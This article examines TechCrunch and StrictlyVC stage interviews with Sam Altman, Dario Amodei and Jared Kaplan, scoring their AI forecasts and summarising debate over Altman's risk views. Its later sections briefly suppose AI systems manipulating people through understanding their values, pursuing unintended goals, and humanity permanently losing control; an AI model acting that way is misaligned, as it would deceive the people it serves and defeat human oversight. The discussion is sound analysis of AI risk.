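# TechCrunch's on-stage interviews with AI lab leaders

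## The events, the interviewers and the surviving record

TechCrunch is a San Francisco news site that covers technology start-ups and their investors. At its conferences and at StrictlyVC, a smaller series of evening events, journalists interview the leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories in front of a live audience. The best-known interview took place in January 2023, when the journalist Connie Loizos questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, six weeks after the company released the chatbot ChatGPT. Later guests included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees. Writers on AI still quote these interviews as evidence of what the laboratories expected and feared, so it matters who staged them and how accurately they were transcribed.

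### Three stages and their owners

StrictlyVC began as a newsletter about venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. In *About Connie*, Loizos dates its founding to late 2013, after she had covered the same field for Thomson Reuters and the San Jose Mercury News. StrictlyVC later added events, which it describes as gatherings of investors, founders and corporate dealmakers in "intimate settings", and it lists Altman among the past speakers.

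Disrupt, TechCrunch's yearly conference, is much larger and includes a start-up contest as well as talks. Moscone Center's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026* lists the latest edition as running for three days in October. The third setting was TechCrunch Sessions: AI, a conference on AI alone that TechCrunch held in Berkeley, California, on 5 June 2025.

The famous Altman interview in January 2023 was not strictly a TechCrunch event, because StrictlyVC still belonged to Loizos, who ran it alone while working as TechCrunch's Silicon Valley editor. TechCrunch bought StrictlyVC that August and made Loizos TechCrunch's editor-in-chief and general manager, according to Axios' *TechCrunch acquires StrictlyVC, appoints Connie Loizos to lead* (2023). Loizos dates the purchase to September and names the buyer as Yahoo, then TechCrunch's parent. StrictlyVC became a sub-brand, and Loizos told Axios that she hoped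 to bring its informal event style to TechCrunch.

TechCrunch had changed hands several times by then. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded it in 2005. AOL paid about $25 million for it in 2010, Verizon took over AOL in 2015, and the private equity firm Apollo bought Yahoo and TechCrunch from Verizon in 2021. In March 2025 Yahoo sold the site to its present owner, the media investment firm Regent, which had bought the publisher of PCWorld and Macworld earlier that week (Axios, *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent*, 2025).

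### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but speakers draw the line in different places, so two people on a stage can agree that AGI is close and mean different things. OpenAI's definition sets a higher bar. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, about OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes it as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans" at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) gives a looser one, AI that reasons as capably as an intelligent human, and calls the definition vague. It was vague enough for Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, to argue in a lawsuit that the company had already reached AGI with GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

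Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe. Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A timeline is how long someone expects it to be before AGI arrives. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be slow or fast.

In January 2023, Altman distinguished between AI timelines and takeoff speed. He described a two-by-two grid, with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other, and said he hoped for a short timeline and a slow takeoff. His words come from *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a partial transcript on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk.

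### The 2019 interview

Loizos had interviewed Altman on a StrictlyVC stage once before, in the spring of 2019. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit in 2015 and had just set up a company that could take investors' money. She asked whether it would make money by licensing its technology or by tailoring algorithms for paying clients. The fullest account of the exchange is in *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a study of the industry's business models. "The honest answer is that we have no idea," Altman replied. OpenAI had never had revenue and had no plan for any. It had made investors what he called a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask that system to work out how to earn them a return.

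The audience laughed. Altman conceded that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about start-ups, and said he believed it anyway.

The company had put much the same thing in writing, which is good reason to think he meant it. In its announcement of the new investment arm, OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake and said it hoped to figure out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Merchant also takes the answer as earnest, but he is more critical. He thinks the prospect of AGI stood in for a business model, and that investors accepted this because a decade of very low interest rates had led them to back scale and ambition ahead of profit. The two readings are compatible, since a sincere belief can also be useful to tell investors.

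At Disrupt on 3 October 2019, after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion that the charity United Way says it raises every year.

OpenAI earned revenue in a more ordinary way than Altman had described, first by selling outside developers access to its models, then by selling subscriptions and business software. People came up with these products before OpenAI had declared that it had built AGI. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, saw company documents that projected just under $30 million of revenue and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022. By mid-2024, annualised revenue had reached $3.4 billion, according to figures Merchant cites.

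Altman has since defended the line. When he appeared on the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast in autumn 2025, one of the hosts, Erik Torenberg, reminded him of it, according to a16z's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. Altman answered that OpenAI had several times asked a current model what to do and had received "an insightful answer we missed". He suggested that perhaps people should take such statements both seriously and literally.

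Torenberg shortened the line to say that OpenAI would ask the AI about its business model. He left out the condition that OpenAI must first build a generally intelligent system, and he left out the investors' return. Good advice from an existing model confirms his version, but it does little to confirm the original, in which that system was to find the profits.

After 2019 the interviews became part of a wider public argument about AI. Three later appearances matter most here.

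| Date | Event | Speaker | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2023 | StrictlyVC evening, Salesforce Tower, San Francisco | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Interview by Connie Loizos, with audience questions |
| September 2023 | TechCrunch Disrupt, San Francisco | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "Fireside chat", an informal interview on stage |
| 5 June 2025 | TechCrunch Sessions: AI, Berkeley | Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic | Interview by Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch |

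Amodei's appearance is remembered for a forecast about AI progress, Kaplan's for his answers about Anthropic's own conduct.

### What survives of an interview

The record of the January 2023 evening is unusually full. StrictlyVC posted the conversation on YouTube as two clips, the first partly about Altman's investment in nuclear fusion and the second entirely about AI. It also released the interview on its podcast as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI*. Only the recording preserves tone and hesitation, but most people who quote the interview work from text.

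The LessWrong transcript is based on an automated transcript of the second clip, lightly edited for clarity and cut to the parts about AI safety. It has five marked gaps and stops before the end. Some names are uncertain. "Alfred Lynn", which has a question mark beside it, is presumably Alfred Lin of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, who has also spoken at StrictlyVC.

The gaps in the transcript matter for anyone interested in something other than safety. Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*, a machine-made summary of the same clip, indicates that the "soft promise" of 2019 came up again that evening, in the discussion of how OpenAI would make money. The transcript omits this passage. A machine summary is poor evidence for anyone's exact words but a fair guide to where in the recording to listen.

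Press reports include details missing from the transcript. Kahn describes a standing-room-only crowd of investors, technologists and journalists on the 46th floor, hoping for news of ChatGPT or OpenAI's next funding round. A speaker on an earlier panel told the audience she knew they were all waiting for Altman. Kahn also quotes Altman playing down his own product as "impressive but not robust", a remark the transcript omits.

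### "The bad case" and "the worst case"

The most quoted sentence of the evening exists in more than one form. An audience member asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. In the LessWrong transcript, he describes the good case at some length, then says that "the bad case", which he notes is important to mention, "is like lights out for all of us". Fortune printed the sentence as "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us", first as a display quotation in Kahn's feature and a day later in Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*.

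A worst case is the most extreme of many possible outcomes. Someone can say that the worst case for a new technology is everyone's death and still expect that, if things go wrong, the outcome will be milder. Hardly anyone who takes AI risk seriously at all would object to that statement. Calling everyone's death "the bad case", as opposed to "the good case", is a much stronger claim, because it suggests that there are only two outcomes and that everyone dies if things go wrong.

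Fortune's version also puts the words "I think" before the claim itself, which makes the claim sound more tentative. In the transcript, those words belong to the aside, where Altman says he thinks the point is important.

Fortune's wording may change little, because the question was about the worst case and Altman may have said "bad" as shorthand for it. The transcript seems closer to what he said, since someone tidying up spoken English would remove a stray "like" and an interrupting aside but would have no reason to add them. Fortune's version of the preceding sentence is also a little smoother than the transcript's. The recording can settle which words Altman used, but not what he meant by them.

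The later print coverage matters more than the one adjective. The headline on Bove's article introduces the quotation with "If it goes badly", which makes clear again that Altman was describing one of two possible outcomes. The article's opening then has him calling the future of AI "a toss-up", which suggests even odds, though he gave no odds in either version of the sentence. Both Fortune pieces also end the quotation before his next remark, so a reader who saw only the quotation would not learn that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse, meaning harm that people do by using an AI system carelessly.

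### What the format allows

One clear advantage of an on-stage interview over a company's blog post is that the speaker does not control the questions. When Altman said he wanted several AGIs with different viewpoints, for example, Loizos asked how their viewpoints could differ if developers trained them all on the same data. The audience could ask questions too, and one of these prompted the disputed "lights out" remark.

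The guest is at least partly prepared, however. Weeks before Amodei's appearance at Disrupt, TechCrunch published a notice of what the conversation would cover. Two machine summaries of that notice share the title *Anthropic's Dario Amodei discusses building safer AI and more at TechCrunch Disrupt*. Best of AI's summary (2023) mentions Anthropic's commercial plans and constitutional AI, the company's method of training a model on a written set of principles. Sumability's adds an industry coalition for testing AI models.

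Time is the tighter constraint. The video of the 2019 interview runs to 53 minutes, and in 2023 Loizos had to cover fusion power, San Francisco politics and remote work as well as the future of AI. Answers that needed a follow-up question often did not get one. Altman called a short timeline with a slow takeoff "the safest world", which is puzzling, since a short timeline leaves less time to prepare. One commenter on the LessWrong transcript guessed that his reason might have something to do with geopolitics. Judging by Video Highlight's summary, the conversation moved on to San Francisco. The same commenter disliked Altman's remark that AI safety thinkers reveal a lot about themselves when they describe AGI, but made some allowance for it because these were "off-the-cuff remarks, held to a lower standard than writing". That seems a good reason to excuse a clumsy phrase, but a less persuasive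 one for excusing a view the speaker has repeated elsewhere.

StrictlyVC also needed speakers who would draw an audience, because it earned its money from sponsors of its newsletter, podcast and events. In *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote that an interviewer's task is to "get the best interviews you can while still getting interviews". He meant this largely as praise for Fridman, a podcaster who had just interviewed Altman for two hours and had asked harder questions than Mowshowitz expected. But the same trade-off applies to any interviewer who hopes a guest will return, as Altman had to StrictlyVC.

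Its effect on any particular question is hard to prove. In January 2023 rumours of a large new Microsoft investment in OpenAI were circulating in the room. "I know you're not crazy about talking about deal-making so we won't," Loizos told Altman, and asked how the partnership was going. "It's great," he said. Eleven days later Microsoft announced the investment, reportedly as much as $10 billion. A blunter question might have lost her some goodwill, and a chief executive in the middle of a funding round would very probably have declined to answer it.

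## Forecasts about AI progress, checked against what followed

Forecasts made on stage are dated and public, so speakers cannot quietly revise them later, but many are too vague to score. In January 2023, for example, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was researching a model that would generate video. OpenAI previewed one, Sora, in February 2024 and released it that December. The remark held up, but Altman gave no date, so it would have held up equally well if Sora had arrived in 2026.

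Later events could have contradicted both Altman's remark about GPT-4 and Amodei's about diminishing returns. It is harder to say what would have counted against Altman's views on the arrival of AGI.

### "Begging to be disappointed"

GPT-4 was the unreleased successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. Loizos asked whether it would come out in the first quarter or first half of 2023. Altman gave no date and said OpenAI would release technology more slowly than people wanted. When she mentioned a picture on Twitter that compared the two models, Altman called the rumours ridiculous and said they had circulated at that volume for six months. "People are begging to be disappointed and they will be," he said, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He said people seemed to expect "an actual AGI", which OpenAI did not have.

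He was predicting two things: that GPT-4 would not be an AGI, and that it would let people down.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 61 days after the interview. The company reported that the model scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom tenth. By the end of March, researchers at Microsoft had described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an AGI, and more than a thousand people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

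By most definitions of AGI, Altman was right that the model was not one, although Musk's lawsuit later disputed this. He seems to have been wrong that the public would be disappointed, since people do not usually ask for a moratorium on something that has let them down. Perhaps he meant only the people who expected an AGI, some of whom may well have been disappointed.

Earlier in the interview, he admitted that he had also misjudged the reaction to ChatGPT. Developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months before OpenAI built a chatbot on it, and he felt the step up from GPT-3 "should have been predictable". He wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated". Both times, he knew the technology better than almost anyone and underestimated how much it would impress everyone else. Playing down a product before its launch also suits the company that sells it, so the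 GPT-4 remark is weak evidence of what he privately expected.

### When AGI would arrive

Loizos asked how far away AGI was, and added that the investor Alfred Lin had expected Altman to say "sooner than you thought". Altman named no year. He said he found the question harder as AGI got closer, because the transition would be "much blurrier" and more gradual than people thought. He expected "hugely different opinions" about when to declare victory.

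Unlike the refusal to name a year, the prediction of a blurry transition to AGI can turn out wrong. It would have been wrong if a single system had been so far ahead of its predecessors that nearly everyone agreed AGI had arrived with it. As of December 2026, that has not happened.

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said models were reaching human level at different times on different tasks. They could already write a page without using the letter E, but they made "really dumb mistakes" in fairly simple mathematical proofs. He contrasted this with an old picture of intelligence as a single scale, where the village idiot and Einstein are very close together and a model would pass through the human range quickly. Such uneven abilities help explain why two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is an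 AGI.

Altman's two-by-two grid of timelines and takeoff speeds gives four possible worlds.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AGI comes soon and improves gradually. People have little time to prepare but can correct mistakes as they go. | AGI comes soon and quickly far surpasses people. There is little time before or after. |
| **Long timeline** | People have many years to prepare, and then a gradual transition. | People have many years to prepare for systems they have not seen, and then little time to correct mistakes. |

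Altman thought the world was heading for a gradual AI transition that would start soon, which he called the safest scenario. An equally gradual transition that starts later looks safer, because it would allow more years of preparation.

The commenter who suspected a geopolitical reason would have understood if Altman had said "better" instead of "safer". Someone who expects alignment to be easy has good reason to want cures for disease and material abundance sooner, but that doesn't explain why sooner would be safer. The commenter guessed that if AGI took too long, China might overtake the West, and its government might care even less about safety. Another, more cynical reader asked what else anyone expected a man in Altman's position to say.

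OpenAI gave its reasons six weeks later in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay under Altman's name. It argues that short timelines make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computer chips that builds up before anyone knows how to make an AGI with them. If the discovery comes late, developers can run the new system on a huge stock of chips at once, instead of waiting for more as they would after an early discovery, and takeoff is abrupt.

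So the two axes are connected, and a short timeline is attractive partly because it makes a slow takeoff more likely. This only partly answers the puzzle, because it gives no reason to prefer a short timeline if takeoff would be slow either way. In that case, the point about coordination is the only reason left. The argument also depends on chips being scarce, and OpenAI has since spent heavily on getting more of them.

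### Amodei at Disrupt 2023

Amodei spoke at Disrupt, which Sumability dates to 19–21 September 2023, eight months after Altman's interview. His interview is much less well documented than Altman's. Best of AI has a machine summary of TechCrunch's report, in which the gist is probably reliable but the exact wording is not. According to that summary, Amodei saw no barrier to large language models growing in size and capability, and he expected no diminishing returns for at least three to four years. The report's headline quotes him on the limits of AI: "I'm not sure there are any."

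Amodei was responding to researchers such as Yejin Choi, who had argued that language models might be unable to do some tasks, however large they became. Simple arithmetic was a common example. Amodei doubted both that such limits existed and that anyone could measure them. He was reportedly more cautious when asked whether a model with a quadrillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, might appear the following year. A model that large by then would be out of line with the scaling laws, which relate a model's sensible size to the computation available to train it.

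The summary's main points all concern scale. TechCrunch had said in advance that the interview would also cover safety topics, but that doesn't show what he said about safety or rules. His confidence in scale was about capabilities. A month earlier, he had told Patel that alignment and values were "not guaranteed to emerge with scale", because a model trained to predict text learns facts about the world, but nothing in that training settles what it should value.

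Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers add data, parameters and computation. Each further step of improvement takes a multiple of the previous computation, perhaps ten times as much, so there are "diminishing returns" in the everyday sense even when scaling works perfectly. Amodei helped to formalise these laws, so he presumably meant that progress would continue as they predict.

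He had also told Patel that failure would look like a 2024 model that was "much bigger and it just wasn't any better". He thought this very unlikely. If it happened, he would suspect a shortage of data or computation, an unsuitable design, or a flaw in next-word prediction itself. Next-word prediction might give too little weight to the rare words that matter most in, for example, a difficult program. If so, developers would have to turn to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at a task.

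The three-year version of his forecast ran out in September 2026. The four-year version runs until September 2027.

### Whether progress has slowed

Progress has not slowed on tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-4, the leading public model when Amodei spoke, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is between eight and nine doublings in 38 months, or one about every four and a half months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way. Even so, diminishing returns should have made the doublings take longer, and Kinniment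 and colleagues found that they now take about 3.6 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

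Both measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are still weak at such work, but a single measurement cannot show how quickly they are improving.

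METR looked for diminishing returns more directly when it examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check some of the best evidence for Amodei's forecast without permission from Anthropic, the company he runs.

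Even so, the three-year version of the forecast has held wherever there are good measurements. When Patel interviewed him again about three years later, Amodei said the exponential had gone "about as I expected", give or take a year or two. A year or two is a wide margin for a forecast that covers only three or four years.

### Bigger models and better models

Amodei's forecast combined two claims, that models would keep growing and that they would keep improving. The claim about improvement has held up better.

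*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures that help separate them. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the scaling laws describe its remaining error, called the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and the pretraining loss does not reflect it.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had near-identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning had brought large gains that did not show up in the loss.

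GPT-4.5 came closest to the test Amodei had described. OpenAI called it the company's largest model when it was released in February 2025. It reached a lower loss than the other three, about 0.876, and scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o. The bigger model was therefore better, and Amodei's failure case did not happen. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a worse loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little. The gaps here are probably large enough to matter.

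Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Outsiders had assumed the number was much higher. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, which now get more capability from the same amount of computation.

*Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published within a week of Disrupt, discusses data, computation and algorithms as separate sources of progress. Amodei expected scaling to keep working even if algorithms stopped improving, but algorithms did improve, so this forecast remains untested.

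Progress in algorithms is also not fully separate from growth in computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory that never scaled up would hardly notice the improvement. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so a model trained with little computation may depend on many experiments that used a lot of it.

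One recent finding fits Amodei's forecast less well. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but capabilities have not sped up to match. A given improvement in prediction may now produce a smaller gain in capability than it used to, which would be a kind of diminishing return. Researchers do not yet agree on the explanation.

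### Whether takeoff will be slow

Altman's hope for a slow takeoff can now be partly tested as well. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If better models speed up the research that produces later models, each gain could make the next one come sooner.

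In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year if the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends heavily on whether it does. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI progress is compounding. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, and then continued at a steady rate. Progress at Anthropic did much the same in late 2025, and neither company has sped up a second time. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because they were not good enough yet, and Anthropic's could be the result of adopting the same training method later.

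Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI is helping but thinks METR gives it too much credit. He uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computation<sup>0.45</sup>

where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone raises the rate by about 46%. Doubling both doubles it. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computation to test them, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

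This disagreement matters for Altman's grid because a single jump in speed followed by steady progress is compatible with the slow takeoff he hoped for, while repeated jumps, each arriving sooner than the last, would point to the fast one. Anthropic's faster trend is only about a year old, which is too short a record to show which pattern it fits.

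## Altman's account of AI risk and the replies to it

Altman's hope for a slow takeoff was part of a wider view of what could go wrong with AI. He explained most of that view in January 2023, when someone in the StrictlyVC audience asked for his best and worst cases. Readers disputed most of the arguments in his answer in the comments beneath the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*.

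### The answer in order

Altman began with the best case, which he called "so unbelievably good" that he struggled to imagine it. With AI's help, people might discover more in one year than humanity had in the previous 70,000. They might send probes across the universe, live in abundance and "resolve deadlocks". He said that anyone who started to describe this future would sound like "a really crazy person".

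Altman then described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". An unedited machine transcript of the whole clip, *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), also has "bad" where Fortune printed "worst". Altman did not explain how the bad case might come about. He immediately turned to something that worried him more in the short term, "an accidental misuse case" in which "someone gets a super powerful". He broke off to say that an AI doesn't wake up and decide to be evil, and he never finished describing the misuse case, though he said he could see it clearly.

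He then teased traditional AI safety thinkers, who he said "reveal a lot more about themselves than they mean to" when they describe AGI. But he thought, as most of them would, that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work, and he wanted to see "much much more" of it.

Alignment makes more sense as a remedy for accidents than for misuse. A system that does what its user really wants should do less damage when that user is careless, but it will also help a user who wants to do harm.

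### The remark about safety thinkers

One reader accused Altman of "inventing a guy to be mad at" and asked who actually thought of AI models as people. The fullest reply was more sympathetic to Altman on this point. Its writer thought people on LessWrong said plenty of silly things, some based on analogies with humans. The writer appears to be Paul Christiano, who led early research at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, since another participant credits the writer with that work.

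Christiano found Altman's remark "dismissive and annoying". It implies that people who expect an AI to behave badly are revealing how they would behave themselves. Christiano allowed that this might be slight evidence against their view, since someone who is merely projecting is less likely to be right. But he considered it a tiny point compared with the actual arguments, which he thought the remark misdescribed. An AI could do great harm without being spiteful, by pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended.

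Some of Altman's critics argued the same way. One raised a "motivated reasoning alert" about his optimism on alignment, arguing that the opposite view would be disastrous for OpenAI. Such a motive is a good reason to check his reasoning carefully, but it cannot show that it is wrong.

### Misuse and misalignment

Christiano agreed with Altman that misuse would do more harm in the short term than misalignment, in which the system itself causes harm by pursuing something its makers did not intend. He added that the short term "could be quite short", and that people care about more than the next few years.

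He compared the harm from misuse with "say a 3% risk of death in 10 years", a figure that was illustrative rather than estimated. If everyone on Earth faced that risk, the expected toll would be about 240 million deaths, roughly three times that of the Second World War. Misuse would have to be very destructive to matter as much. With a risk that large, Altman could be right about which harm comes first and still have the wrong priority.

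Christiano gave about a 50% chance that worries about misalignment were "totally overblown", because the problems would either arrive too late to matter or be very easy to fix. Confident people on both sides annoyed him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about alignment, frustrated him more than Altman did, because Yudkowsky was in some sense on his side, but Altman worried him more. Erring in Altman's direction could make humanity permanently lose control of its future.

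He also thought the line between the two kinds of harm was blurry. Suppose OpenAI trains a misaligned model, and someone steals it and deploys it recklessly. OpenAI could fairly call this misuse, but the theft becomes a catastrophe because the model is misaligned. Two people could agree on every detail and still classify the case differently, which makes "misuse first" easier to defend but less informative.

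Richard Ngo, who had researched the subject at OpenAI, went further in a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He proposed, partly as a provocation, that people stop using the distinction.

A later remark of Altman's is also hard to classify. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. Accidents still worried him most, but this kind may involve neither a careless user nor a plan on the system's part.

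### "Almost the same thing"

Altman ended his answer by saying that capabilities and alignment research were "almost the same thing". He objected to people treating them as "orthogonal vectors", with progress in one bringing no progress in the other. On that view, he said, capabilities researchers are bad and alignment researchers are good. He said that progress in capabilities had made systems safer, that progress in safety had made them more capable, and that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was "just gonna solve all of these problems".

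He gave no example, but an obvious one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he began working on the method at OpenAI in 2017 as a first step towards harder alignment problems. He had considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, so a technique from alignment research helped make a very successful product.

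One commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same history, pointing out that GPT-3 was powerful but not particularly aligned, and that OpenAI had to invent new methods to make it do what people wanted. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models are automatically aligned. It is weaker evidence against Altman's claim that capability and alignment research help each other, since the new methods were themselves a form of deep learning.

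Altman had given another reason for optimism earlier in the evening. He said that before language models, DeepMind had agents play games in which they tried to deceive and kill each other, which "could have gone in a bad direction". A language model can be told in plain words which values to follow. He imagined users writing a few pages about their values, which the AI would read, think about and act on. He admitted that this did not work perfectly yet. The same commenter replied that understanding people's values is different from caring about them, and that an AI could use its understanding to manipulate people.

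Altman's remarks did not necessarily contradict the orthogonality thesis, though some readers thought they did. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. It is about which minds are possible, and Altman was talking about the systems that developers build. The commenter accepted the thesis but did not find it very useful, because what matters in practice is how strongly capability and alignment are correlated.

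Christiano's main objection holds even if capability and safety are strongly correlated. He was most concerned about AI systems that are "trying" to cause harm. A weak system cannot kill anyone, however badly it is trained. A strong one could, but it might also understand that people do not want to die, and act accordingly. If strong systems do act that way, they will be safe whenever they arrive, and if not, building them sooner brings the danger closer. Either way, making weak systems smarter faster does not protect anyone, because the weak systems could not have killed people.

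The risk from an AI system depends on both its capability and how much its developers know about alignment. Altman had seen models become better behaved as they became more capable, but alignment knowledge was growing too, so the trend cannot show how much of the improvement came from capability alone. The most important factor is how much developers know about alignment when systems become capable enough to cause a disaster. Faster work on capabilities brings that moment forward and may leave less time to learn about alignment first.

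Speed would help in one situation, where systems could already kill people and became less dangerous with each improvement. Moving faster would then shorten the dangerous period. Christiano thought this was obviously not the situation in 2023, and he saw no plausible way for it to arise.

He did accept that smarter systems make fewer mistakes, so a better AI is less likely to misread a situation and crash a car, cause a nuclear meltdown or start a war. He thought such errors could do significant harm but were only a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research.

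### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Another audience member asked Altman about safety in other fields, such as self-driving cars. He replied that engineers had learned much over seven or eight decades about building safe systems, and that much of this would apply to narrow uses of AI. But he called AGI "really different". He said the stakes were so high, and irreversible situations so easy to imagine, that it needed "a new set of safety processes and standards".

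This answer is in tension with the idea that deep learning will solve alignment as it advances. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, which works only if people survive them. The possibility of a single irreversible failure is also central to the argument of the traditional safety thinkers Altman had just teased.

His policy of gradual release partly reconciles the two. He wanted society to meet weak systems early, while the stakes were "still relatively low", which lets developers correct many mistakes before they become serious. But if some failures appear only in systems strong enough to do irreversible damage, experience with weaker ones may give little warning of them, and the new processes he called for would have to work the first time.

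### Whether safety research speeds up dangerous progress

If the two kinds of research overlap as much as Altman said, safety research may speed up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano and another commenter argued about this at length.

The other commenter wanted safety researchers to avoid, as far as they could, advancing general capabilities. Work on detecting anomalies or hidden flaws in a model, for example, could make it safer without making it much smarter. The commenter cited InstructGPT as a cautionary example. An alignment team at OpenAI trained this earlier model with human feedback, and it helped ChatGPT arrive far sooner. ChatGPT then alarmed Google and drew billions of dollars into AI.

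Christiano doubted that researchers could separate the two so neatly. Companies hesitate to deploy models that are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so almost any real improvement in reliability makes AI more valuable. The other commenter replied that commercial value differs from general capability. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures can make it worse at classifying ordinary ones.

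They also disagreed about how to weigh the costs. The other commenter cared about the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. Christiano preferred to subtract:

safety progress − *X* × acceleration of timelines

where *X* is the cost of each unit of acceleration. Compare a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities with one that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities. The first has the better ratio. On Christiano's formula the second scores 10 − *X* against 1, so it is better as long as *X* is below nine.

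He also roughly estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about advancing capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would add perhaps 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends heavily on computation. He called this a rough argument and said the facts of a particular case could overturn it.

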